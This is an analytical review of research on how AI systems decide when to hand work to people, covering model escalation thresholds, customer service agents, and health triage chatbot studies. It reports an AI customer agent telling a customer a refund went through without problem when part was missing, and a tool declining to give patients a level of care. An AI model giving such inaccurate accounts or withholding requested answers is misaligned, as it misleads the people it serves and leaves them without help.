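DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy stated in the hint to estimate the stated accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The threshold formula converts this into an implied cost ratio, which is how many times worse a mistake would have to be than an escalation to justify that threshold.

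| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts didn't specify how bad a mistake is compared with escalating. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same escalation policy, its system would go from treating a mistake as 11 times as bad as escalating to treating it as twice as bad. Model size didn't predict the threshold, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5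 model was less cautious.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer how confident it was. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this confidence exceeded the model's accuracy. Confidence and caution were largely unrelated. For example, Mixtral 8x7B was one of the two most cautious models, but its implied confidence was 97%. Average accuracy across the models was 75% to 80%. These confidence figures are rough, because they assume that a model escalates steadily less as accuracy rises, and several models didn't.

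DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tested whether a prompt could move the threshold. They set the penalty for a wrong action at four times the penalty for escalating, so the best policy was to escalate whenever the stated accuracy was below 75%. They then counted how often two models made the right choice.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
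| The hint and the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| The hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| The hint, the cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low scores in the first row are unsurprising, since nobody had told the models the costs. The second row is more informative because Qwen3.5-9B hardly used the cost ratio until it could also reason at length. Adding a sentence about costs to a prompt may therefore achieve little with a small model. Reasoning without the cost ratio didn't help either, because Qwen predicted better but also escalated less. The tests with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

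Finally, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to multiply the error rate (100% minus the accuracy in the hint) by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 4, for instance, the result is 0.8, so the model should act. The trained model scored 100% on all four main datasets with the original wording, including the film ratings, which its training had left out.

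This is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt included the model's accuracy, the one number that is hard to know. The model had learned to do a short calculation, but not to tell when its predictions were likely to be wrong. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model did the same calculation with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

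Even 84% overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. At a cost ratio of 50, it should escalate when accuracy is below 98%, so any invented figure in that range leads it to escalate, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 2, the same figures lead it to act, which is usually right too. The exact accuracy matters most when the threshold is close to the invented figures. This happens at a ratio of 4, where the model got only 48% to 68% of choices right.

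The method could still help a company that measures accuracy separately, for instance by having staff check a sample of each kind of case, and puts the figure in the prompt. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so a company would have to measure the threshold of whichever model it uses.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. A reward that counts only correct answers encourages guessing, because a guess may earn something while stopping earns nothing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an option to stop, which earns a fixed reward and can trigger a handoff. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and stopping 0.9, the best strategy is to stop whenever the chance of being right is below 90%. The reward for stopping therefore acts as the threshold.

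A bare refusal gives the next person little information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for declining a question that has no answer, and rewards it further if its clarification matches a reference. A similar reward could train a gatekeeper to attach a useful note to each case it hands over.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a customer service agent for T-Tech's referral programme. The agent can answer, ask a question or hand over. The reward for an answer depends mainly on whether its claims are supported by the records the agent looked up, and also on how much of the human operator's verified information the answer includes.

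In an eight-day randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the old scripted bot. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the higher closure rate didn't come from more customers giving up. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the 722 conversation segments they checked. These results are good evidence that the agent handles referral questions better than the old bot.

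It is weaker evidence that the agent learned when to hand over. Stoianov and colleagues also tested the agent on 500 conversations that the old bot had failed to automate and a person had handled. The agent gave a written answer in 88.9% of them, compared with 60.2% for a version trained to imitate a stronger model. But the imitating version more often chose a response that met the customer's need (80.4% compared with 71.5%). The agent may have learned from the reward to give well-supported answers in some conversations where another response would have been better. The test doesn't separate missed handoffs from other responses that failed to meet the customer's need.

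### Labels that record habits

Records of past handoffs show what staff did, which isn't always what the case required. At the US bank described earlier, agents differed widely in how often they transferred calls, and the typical rate fell after the bank introduced its new scorecard. A model trained on calls from before the change would learn to hand over more often than one trained on later calls, even if the customers' problems were the same.

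Borovkov and colleagues measured how common such labels can be. While T-Tech's system is learning, it suggests each action and an operator accepts or rejects it. A second model, called a critic, learns from these choices to predict whether an operator would accept an action. The system later carries out an important action only if the critic's score is high enough, and otherwise hands over to a person.

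Operators rejected 9,370 suggestions over four days. From samples of these, reviewers estimated that 37.2% were acceptable and 43.2% were model mistakes. When the suggestion was acceptable, operators had often softened the wording, made an optional check or followed a different but valid procedure. Some of those extra checks may have been worthwhile. But a critic that treats every rejection as a mistake will hand over work that the system could have done.

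The reviewers looked only at rejections, so they didn't measure how often operators accepted bad suggestions. An operator in a hurry may accept one, which teaches the critic to let the system act when it should hand over. Operators accepted 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a chat to a colleague, compared with 50.8% of suggested messages. The model may have been good at choosing chats to transfer, or it may have copied the habits of the operators it learned from, who then agreed with it.

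The critic still improved precision, to 74.7% from 70.8% when the system relied on the first model's confidence. In a randomised comparison with operators working alone, the full system cut operators' time per customer by 39% with no significant change in quality, and it completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Borovkov and colleagues restricted automation to low-risk actions, so the result doesn't show that labels like these would be good enough for emergencies.

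More data can reduce the effect of one operator's quirks, but not of a habit that the whole team shares. If everyone passes pricing questions to a specialist, the log contains no example of an operator answering one, and a model trained on that log will pass them on too.

An operator's choice can also be right for the operator but wrong for the agent. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from operators' replies and found that the agent's sources fully supported only 74.8% of them. About half of the unsupported claims involved customer records that were missing or incomplete in the agent's data. When an operator can see a customer's record but the agent can't, the operator should answer and the agent should hand over. An agent trained to copy the operator would learn to answer anyway, so Stoianov and colleagues gave credit only for claims that the agent's sources supported.

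Borovkov and colleagues suggest replacing accept and reject with more detailed labels, such as "acceptable with minor edits" and "missing verification". Another approach is to record whether the person's help made a difference. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's policy for requesting help using data on how useful past interventions had been and how much progress the robot made alone. In missions with human supervisors, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse.

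A surgery could do something similar by having receptionists note whether they did anything for a caller that the software couldn't have done. This would identify unneeded handoffs, but calls that never reached a receptionist would still have no label. Liu and colleagues avoided that gap by having experts read conversations that no human agent had joined. But those experts could judge only the text, so a customer who politely accepted a wrong answer might have seemed not to need a person.

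## How well do AI systems send patients to the right level of care?

Many people now ask a chatbot whether they need to see a doctor. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot that helps with that decision is a gatekeeper, but it usually escalates only by advising the patient to see a doctor or go to an emergency department.

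Researchers mostly test this advice with vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented patients. They decide in advance how urgently each patient needs care. This avoids the selective labels problem, because they know the right answer even for patients the chatbot tells to stay at home. But the choice of patients can change the result a great deal.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

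The researchers started with 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine and wrote two versions of each. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and heart rate. They sent the chatbot 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard for the patient to get care. They collected 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

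Every prompt told the chatbot to choose one of four levels of care. Three doctors had independently used clinical guidelines to set the right level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They settled on a single right level for half of the vignettes, which are the ones in the table, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

| What the patient needed | Responses | Right level | Too little care | Too much care |
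|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 52% in the last row, which made the news, means that 33 of 64 responses told a patient with an emergency to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Those 64 responses concern only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The 16 variants of each vignette describe almost the same patient, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 different patients would be.

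After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health was correct in all 128 responses about these, although OpenAI may have updated the model by then. Across all six illnesses, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses (17%).

Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the product misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses. The asthma case may be more informative than the stroke case, because a person whose breathing has slowly got worse overnight might well ask a chatbot, whereas most people would probably call an ambulance without consulting one if their face suddenly drooped.

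The result also depends on which cases count as clear emergencies. In 12 of the 30 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the gut, the doctors accepted either the emergency department or a wait of 24–48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose one of these two options in 99.5% of its responses to those scenarios. If the doctors had accepted only the emergency department, some of these responses might have counted as misses.

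The chatbot sent 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor. That share fell from 95% to 34% when test results were included. Some of these errors are understandable. For a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, probably from haemorrhoids, it recommended a doctor in 31 of 32 responses, and many people would want a doctor to check that. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the chatbot sent no patients without an emergency to the emergency room. That can be true only of the milder cases, because in 35 responses (the 21.9% in the third row), it sent people to an emergency department when a doctor's appointment within two days would have been enough.

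### Naming the danger and advising a wait

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's oxygen is low, their peak flow (how hard they can blow out) is 320 against a personal best of 520, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly high. The carbon dioxide result is the most worrying. Fast breathing normally clears extra carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient's breathing is starting to fail.

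One ChatGPT Health response described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Several other responses gave the same reassurance. A patient who can no longer finish a sentence is already seriously ill, so waiting for that sign misses the period when treatment is easiest.

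In one version of the diabetes case, the 23-year-old patient has thirst, mild nausea and blood results that meet the definition of ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health advised waiting in five of its 16 responses. One described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but cited the patient's alertness and ability to sip fluids as reassuring. The researchers note that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. When the blood results were left out, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times. Reassuring details, such as normal kidney function, may have outweighed the dangerous ones.

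These mistakes came more from the escalation policy than from gaps in medical knowledge. The chatbot had identified the problem, but its threshold for recommending emergency care was too high. Several of these answers would have passed a test of diagnosis alone.

Handing over cases when the AI's confidence was low wouldn't have caught these errors either. Ramaswamy and colleagues prompted ChatGPT Health to state its confidence, which averaged 79% when it chose the right level of care and 76% when it didn't. Confidence no longer predicted accuracy once they accounted for some vignettes being harder than others.

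### Playing symptoms down

The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of friends or family minimising the symptoms. This measures how often the advice changed from the chatbot's baseline answer in vignettes with two acceptable levels of care, so it does not mean nearly 12 times as many dangerous mistakes. The advice changed in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a remark and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without. The odds ratio calculated directly from those counts is about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

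Of the 40 responses that changed, with or without the remark, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent. In clear cases of at least moderate urgency, the chatbot recommended too little care 13.4% of the time when somebody had played the symptoms down and 17.9% of the time when nobody had, a difference that could be due to chance. The remark made borderline advice less stable, but there is little evidence that it made the chatbot miss emergencies.

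The patient's race and gender had no statistically significant effect. But the estimate for race is very imprecise and is compatible with Black patients having from half to more than seven times the odds of receiving too little care.

### Crisis messages that came and went

ChatGPT Health can also show a banner headed "Help is available", with a link to the US suicide and crisis line. The researchers first noticed a problem with the banner in a scenario where a patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the patient also gave normal laboratory results, which don't show whether someone is suicidal.

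A further test used seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without laboratory results, making 14 vignettes that produced 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 of the responses, all from only four vignettes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues go further and conclude that the banner appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind than when they did. The evidence for this is weak. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had identified a method and 23 of 96 when they hadn't, but all 23 came from one scenario. The evidence that the banner appeared inconsistently is much stronger, and this matters because the banner is a backup for when the written advice falls short. The advice was usually adequate. In the psychiatric vignettes with one right answer, only one response in 64 recommended too little care.

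### OpenAI's reply and the reviewers' doubts

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that patients can answer follow-up questions in ChatGPT Health, and that only a limited number of people had access while the company worked on safety. Ruani, a researcher, replied in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* that a plausible risk of harm is enough to justify stronger safeguards, even if the evidence for it comes from a simulation.

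The journal's reviewers had raised similar doubts before publication. One noted that real patients write long, disorganised messages and that people in a true emergency are more likely to ring for an ambulance. Another objected to making the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and wanted open-ended answers. The same reviewer argued that the chatbot hadn't really faced 960 tests if most of the variations made no difference, and that it seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper first suggested.

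Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted several of these points and described the study as a stress test. They also argued that their results were probably a best case, because the vignettes were complete and well organised and real messages often aren't. That would be right if a chatbot had to answer from a single message, but one that asks for the missing facts could do better with a real patient than with a vignette, provided the patient answers.

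### How much depends on the format?

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about letters. They gave the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. For each vignette, they changed the wording of the patient's message, the form of the answer, or both. The table shows how often the six models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis patients.

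| Patient's message | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with a letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary prose | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

The models scored worse when they answered freely than when they chose a letter, the opposite of what critics of the letter format had expected. Much of the difference came from the scoring. A typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the two AI judges often scored this as 24–48 hours. Every miss in the prose answers was of this kind.

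An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation improves triage, but the current version withdraws that as a general claim. The earlier claim rested on a separate set of 17 scenarios, where the answer format sometimes had the opposite effect. On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from four runs to 25.

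A single percentage from one format is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave. But format doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 13 of its 16 responses, including for the plain version that the other models received. The researchers recorded it as running on GPT-5-mini, a small model, while most of the six were larger or had more time to reason. A weakness in the product is therefore a more likely explanation than format for this case.

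The asthma vignette without test results is more debatable. All six models did poorly on it in every format, but the doctor who checked the replication disagreed with the original study that asthma patients like this one needed emergency department care immediately. Three doctors and two sets of guidelines supported the original label, so one dissenting opinion doesn't overturn it, but it does show that some "misses" are disagreements between doctors.

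Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried instructing the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needed to be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level of care for 90.0% of vignettes, compared with 81.7% under the original prompt. They ran this only once, and the wording of the patients' messages was also different, but the instruction is easy to try.

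### The same patients in a tool for doctors

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature to answer doctors' questions. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

OpenEvidence under-triaged eight of the 64 emergency prompts (12.5%), while ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the same 64 (51.6%). All eight of OpenEvidence's misses came from vignettes without test results. Remarks that played down the symptoms had no detectable effect.

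OpenEvidence was no better with mild cases, sending 68.0% of patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. It missed far fewer necessary escalations without adding many unnecessary ones in mild cases. This suggests that it was better at recognizing these emergencies, not just more cautious with everyone. But there were only two emergency illnesses, so it may just have handled asthma better.

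OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of care in 65 responses (6.8%). All 65 were to vignettes without test results in which the patient needed no care or only a routine appointment. Jia and colleagues count these refusals separately from right and wrong answers. A refusal may usefully prompt a doctor to get more information, but it would leave a patient at home without an answer.

### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

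Psychiatric emergencies are harder to define because there may be no blood test or heart rate to judge by. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 vignettes with the help of a language model for *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Each vignette was one long message, from the patient or someone else such as a relative, with everything needed to judge the urgency. The four levels of urgency were routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours and immediate assessment.

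The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The true average for similar chatbots and cases could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. When the researchers instead defined emergencies as vignettes that at least 75% of clinicians had rated as emergencies, the chatbots under-triaged 8.1% of them.

The misses were much like the asthma case. In one vignette, a person with severe panic disorder had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots recommended assessment within 24–48 hours, often because the person had no suicidal plan or psychosis. Their answers noted the person's severe decline but gave more weight to the absence of a classic warning sign. In another vignette, a man hearing voices had tried to break into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife, and Llama 4 Maverick recommended assessment within 24–48 hours. The chatbots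 rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses, as they did for nearly every answer.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overstate urgency more. Mistral Large caught all 28 emergencies but put none of the 28 patients who needed an assessment within a week at the right level.

However, a chatbot can both miss emergencies and overrate the urgency of routine cases. Qwen3-235B missed eight of 28 emergencies and got 29% of routine cases right, rating the rest as too urgent. Grok-4 missed one emergency in 26 and had the highest overall accuracy, 71.8%. A company can therefore sometimes reduce both errors by choosing a different model.

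Most chatbots ranked the patients in roughly the right order but set the cutoffs between levels in different places. This makes a simple correction possible. If a chatbot's answer is "within 24–48 hours" for most patients who need to be seen within a week, its operator can treat that answer as "within a week" and leave its other answers unchanged.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used one set of messages to work out the best relabelling for each chatbot. They then applied it to newly written messages about the same patients, using the 13 chatbots still available. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies than before.

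The correction needs no retraining, but the new messages described the same 112 patients, so the gain might be smaller with new patients. Also, if an operator reads "within 24–48 hours" as "within a week", an emergency that the chatbot had already underestimated gets an even longer wait. The longer wait wouldn't change the share of emergencies caught, because the patient counts as missed either way.

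Two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level of care only 63% of the time, and they disagreed most about the middle levels, where the chatbots also did worst. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a rival health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings. None of the 15 chatbots tested was Microsoft's.

The 5.5% and ChatGPT Health's 52% come from different illnesses and products, and the 52% is based on just two scenarios. The gap therefore doesn't show that chatbots handle psychiatric emergencies ten times better than physical ones.

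### When the facts arrive in stages

All the tests so far gave the chatbot all the details of the case at once. A real patient might begin with "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The best response is usually to ask a question. If the patient then mentions weakness on one side of the body, they need an ambulance, but if they skipped lunch and felt better after eating, they can probably stay at home.

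CARE-Bench, a benchmark by Hua and colleagues, tests whether AI systems send patients to the right level of care. It contains 500 cases adapted from medical conversations and questions. Each case reveals the patient's story in one to three stages. At each stage, the right action is to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent professional care or urgent care. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages, first with only the patient's words and then with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do.

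The models asked for more information in only 19.0% of the cases where that was the right action, and the added instruction raised this to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend non-urgent care before they had enough information to choose. In a real conversation, this could stop a patient from mentioning a symptom that would have changed the advice.

The models did better once they had all the facts. With the added instruction, they chose the right action in 58.4% of all stages in the public test set and in 73.9% of final stages. Part of that difference may be because final stages less often require a question. The models got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases.

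Here too, models differed in which error they made more often. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of cases where the patient didn't need it or hadn't yet said enough. Gemini Pro did so in only 14.6% of those cases, but it missed 37.3% of urgent ones. Even HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for health care, missed 56.9% of urgent cases.

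The scoring has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the models' answers, although two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of a sample of its classifications. The researchers also limited answers to about 225 words, which could cut off questions that come late in an answer. When they put the dizziness question to ChatGPT, for example, it gave advice and a long list of warning signs before it asked anything. But the limit may have affected only 4% of answers with the added instruction, far too few to explain why two-thirds of the needed questions were missing.

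Hua and colleagues see such a mixed answer as a problem because a dizzy person may not be able to find the next step in it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are more sympathetic to conditional advice. In their test, 60% of prose answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and they consider this a reasonable way to open a conversation. Which view is right depends on what the patient does next. "Go now if your ketones are high" works for someone who owns a ketone meter and uses it, but it leaves anyone else with a decision the chatbot was supposed to help them make.

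A model might also fix on the first complaint and ignore what comes later. CARE-Bench can't show whether this happens, because at each stage the model receives everything the patient has said so far as one new message, without its own earlier answers. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues cite work by McCoy and colleagues in which models often failed to revise a clinical decision properly when new evidence appeared. If that carries over to triage, a chatbot that first attributes chest pain to indigestion might keep doing so after the patient mentions a numb arm. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that could detect this, in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance and the chatbot can ask questions before it decides.

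A system can also ask about the most dangerous possibilities first and stop early if the answer is clear. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) evaluated 16 models that give a probability for each level of care instead of writing an answer. The best model agreed with an existing triage algorithm in only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. But given only the patient's basic details, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency about 87% of the time.

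With a 5% error margin, that model could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency, and the rest would continue with the full set of questions. Bontrup recommends using it to shorten assessments, not to replace existing triage software. Each service would have to choose its own margin. A 5% error rate would be hard to accept if most errors were missed emergencies.

### What happens when people use the advice

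In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford had about 1,300 people use chatbots to choose a level of care for invented medical situations. According to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the model gave accurate advice on its own, but accuracy fell dramatically when real people supplied the information. Some people left out important details or misread the answer. The model also contributed to the errors by sometimes focusing on a single term or responding differently to similar symptoms.

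The experiment used models from 2024, so it doesn't show how accurate today's chatbots are. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer answers. But people can still forget to mention a symptom, and CARE-Bench suggests that many newer models don't ask about it. The Oxford result also weakens the argument that conversation will naturally correct the errors found in vignette tests, because conversation introduced new errors here.

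Evidence from actual services is scarcer. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do, and what care they sought, after using an AI symptom checker. Patients were less uncertain afterwards and made more appropriate use of health care. These outcomes are closer to what matters than a vignette score. However, an overall improvement can come mostly from mild cases, because they are far more common, and can hide a few missed emergencies.

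OpenAI says its models have improved since the ChatGPT Health study. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a comparison in which doctors wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of doctors found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or failed to refer patients less often than those doctors or older models did. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the results cover the quality of written answers, not what patients did after reading them.

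OpenAI also monitors real conversations and reports that the share of health responses flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The drop is welcome, but it is weak evidence that fewer escalations are being missed. An answer to the asthma patient could get every fact about carbon dioxide and inhalers right and still recommend waiting too long.

Gizmodo reports that AI tools can now renew prescriptions in Utah, where the company Doctronic is taking part in a pilot. Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than triage, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine. The system still has to recognise when a request should go to a doctor, for instance because the patient mentions a new side effect or has started another drug. To measure how well it does this, doctors would need to check a random sample of the renewals it approved on its own, because the number of successful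 renewals wouldn't show it.

### Comparison with nurses and phone triage

People who triage patients often make mistakes, so a chatbot's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. In the Dutch telephone test described earlier, staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls and overestimated it in 1%. By contrast, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in about 13% of responses for patients who needed a doctor within weeks or within 24–48 hours, and too little in about 3%.

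That doesn't mean ChatGPT Health is safer than the Dutch staff, because they had to find out what was wrong by asking questions over the phone, while the chatbot received the facts in an organised list. The two studies also used different patients and different levels of urgency. The chatbots in all these tests received typed text, so they avoided the problem of some AI receptionists mishearing callers.

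For emergencies, the closest human figure comes from the KERNset paper, in which about half of calls from high-risk simulated patients were potentially unsafe. The similarity to ChatGPT Health's 52% is mostly a coincidence, because researchers chose the patients in both cases and the nurse in a "potentially unsafe" call didn't necessarily recommend too little care.

A fairer comparison would have actors present the same symptoms to nurses and to chatbots, giving further details only when asked. It would cover many more than two kinds of emergency and count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones. It should also include people who contact neither, because some patients who use a chatbot at night would otherwise wait and see.

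## What happens when a customer service AI hands over to a person?

A health chatbot can tell someone to go to hospital, but it usually can't bring a doctor into the conversation. In customer service, a worker can take over the same chat, so researchers can measure how well the handover goes. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site, covering 647 workers and 680,676 chats.

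For the first two weeks of August, these workers handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them, chosen at random, supervised an AI that answered their standardised chats while they handled the rest. The other 345 worked without the AI. Alibaba labelled chats in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the AI, and about 6% were suitable. The labels let Wang and colleagues compare the same kinds of chats across the two groups.

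After the monitoring software or the supervising worker escalated a chat, the worker finished it. In one example, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through without any problem, and the customer asked where the money was. A worker took over, explained that the refund request had left out a service fee, and arranged to return the rest.

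### Faster chats, lower ratings

In suitable chats, the AI reduced duration by 16.8%, but the average customer rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Customers rated only 17% of chats, but the response rate was similar in both groups.

It is less clear whether the AI solved as many problems as people did. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. That could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the results by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The paper's main result, that repeat contacts did not change significantly, is therefore weak evidence that they stayed the same.

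The supervising workers also did slightly better on the chats they handled themselves. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.091 points, and workers switched away from them less often. The AI may have freed some of their attention. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a fixed amount for each chat suitable for the AI, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for the chats they handled themselves.

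Ratings across all chats didn't change significantly because the AI handled too few of them to bring the average down. A manager who looked only at the overall average would have missed the problem. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once suitable chats made up more than about 18% of the total.

### Which handoffs worked

Workers took over 65% of the AI's chats. To see how these went, Wang and colleagues sorted them by type of escalation and matched each with a similar chat that a person had handled from start to finish.

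| Type of escalation | Share of AI chats | Duration, as published | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: software found the request was beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.007* |
| Emotional: software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.524 |
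| None | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.858 |

An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance. The table gives two figures for duration because the published percentages are differences in logarithms, which are close to ordinary percentages only when they are small. For example, chats without an escalation were about half as long as the matched chats, but the published figure would imply a third as long if read as an ordinary percentage. The overall fall, published as 16.8%, is about 15% after the same correction.

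Technical escalations went well. Customers spent longer in the chat, but ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as for matched requests handled entirely by a person. The escalated requests were probably harder, since the AI couldn't resolve them, which makes the result more impressive.

Emotional escalations went badly on every measure, but the AI may not have caused all of the damage. Workers were randomly assigned to get the AI, but which chats escalated wasn't random, so the table depends on how good the matching was. Each pair of chats had a similar issue, customer and worker, and a language model checked that the customers' opening messages were similar in tone and urgency. None of this identifies which customers in the comparison group would have become angry later.

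Two customers may open with the same polite question about a refund when one of them has already been waiting for a month. That customer is more likely to lose patience, whoever answers. The emotional group contains only customers who showed frustration or doubt, while many of their matches presumably stayed calm. So some of the 0.928-point fall would probably have happened without the AI.

This bias should favour the AI in the chats that never escalated. Neither the software nor the worker had intervened in these chats, so they should have been easier than average, yet their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated, since repeat contacts hardly differed from those in the matched chats. But easier chats should have led to fewer repeat contacts. Some of these chats may have been missed escalations, in which the customer needed a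 person but nobody noticed.

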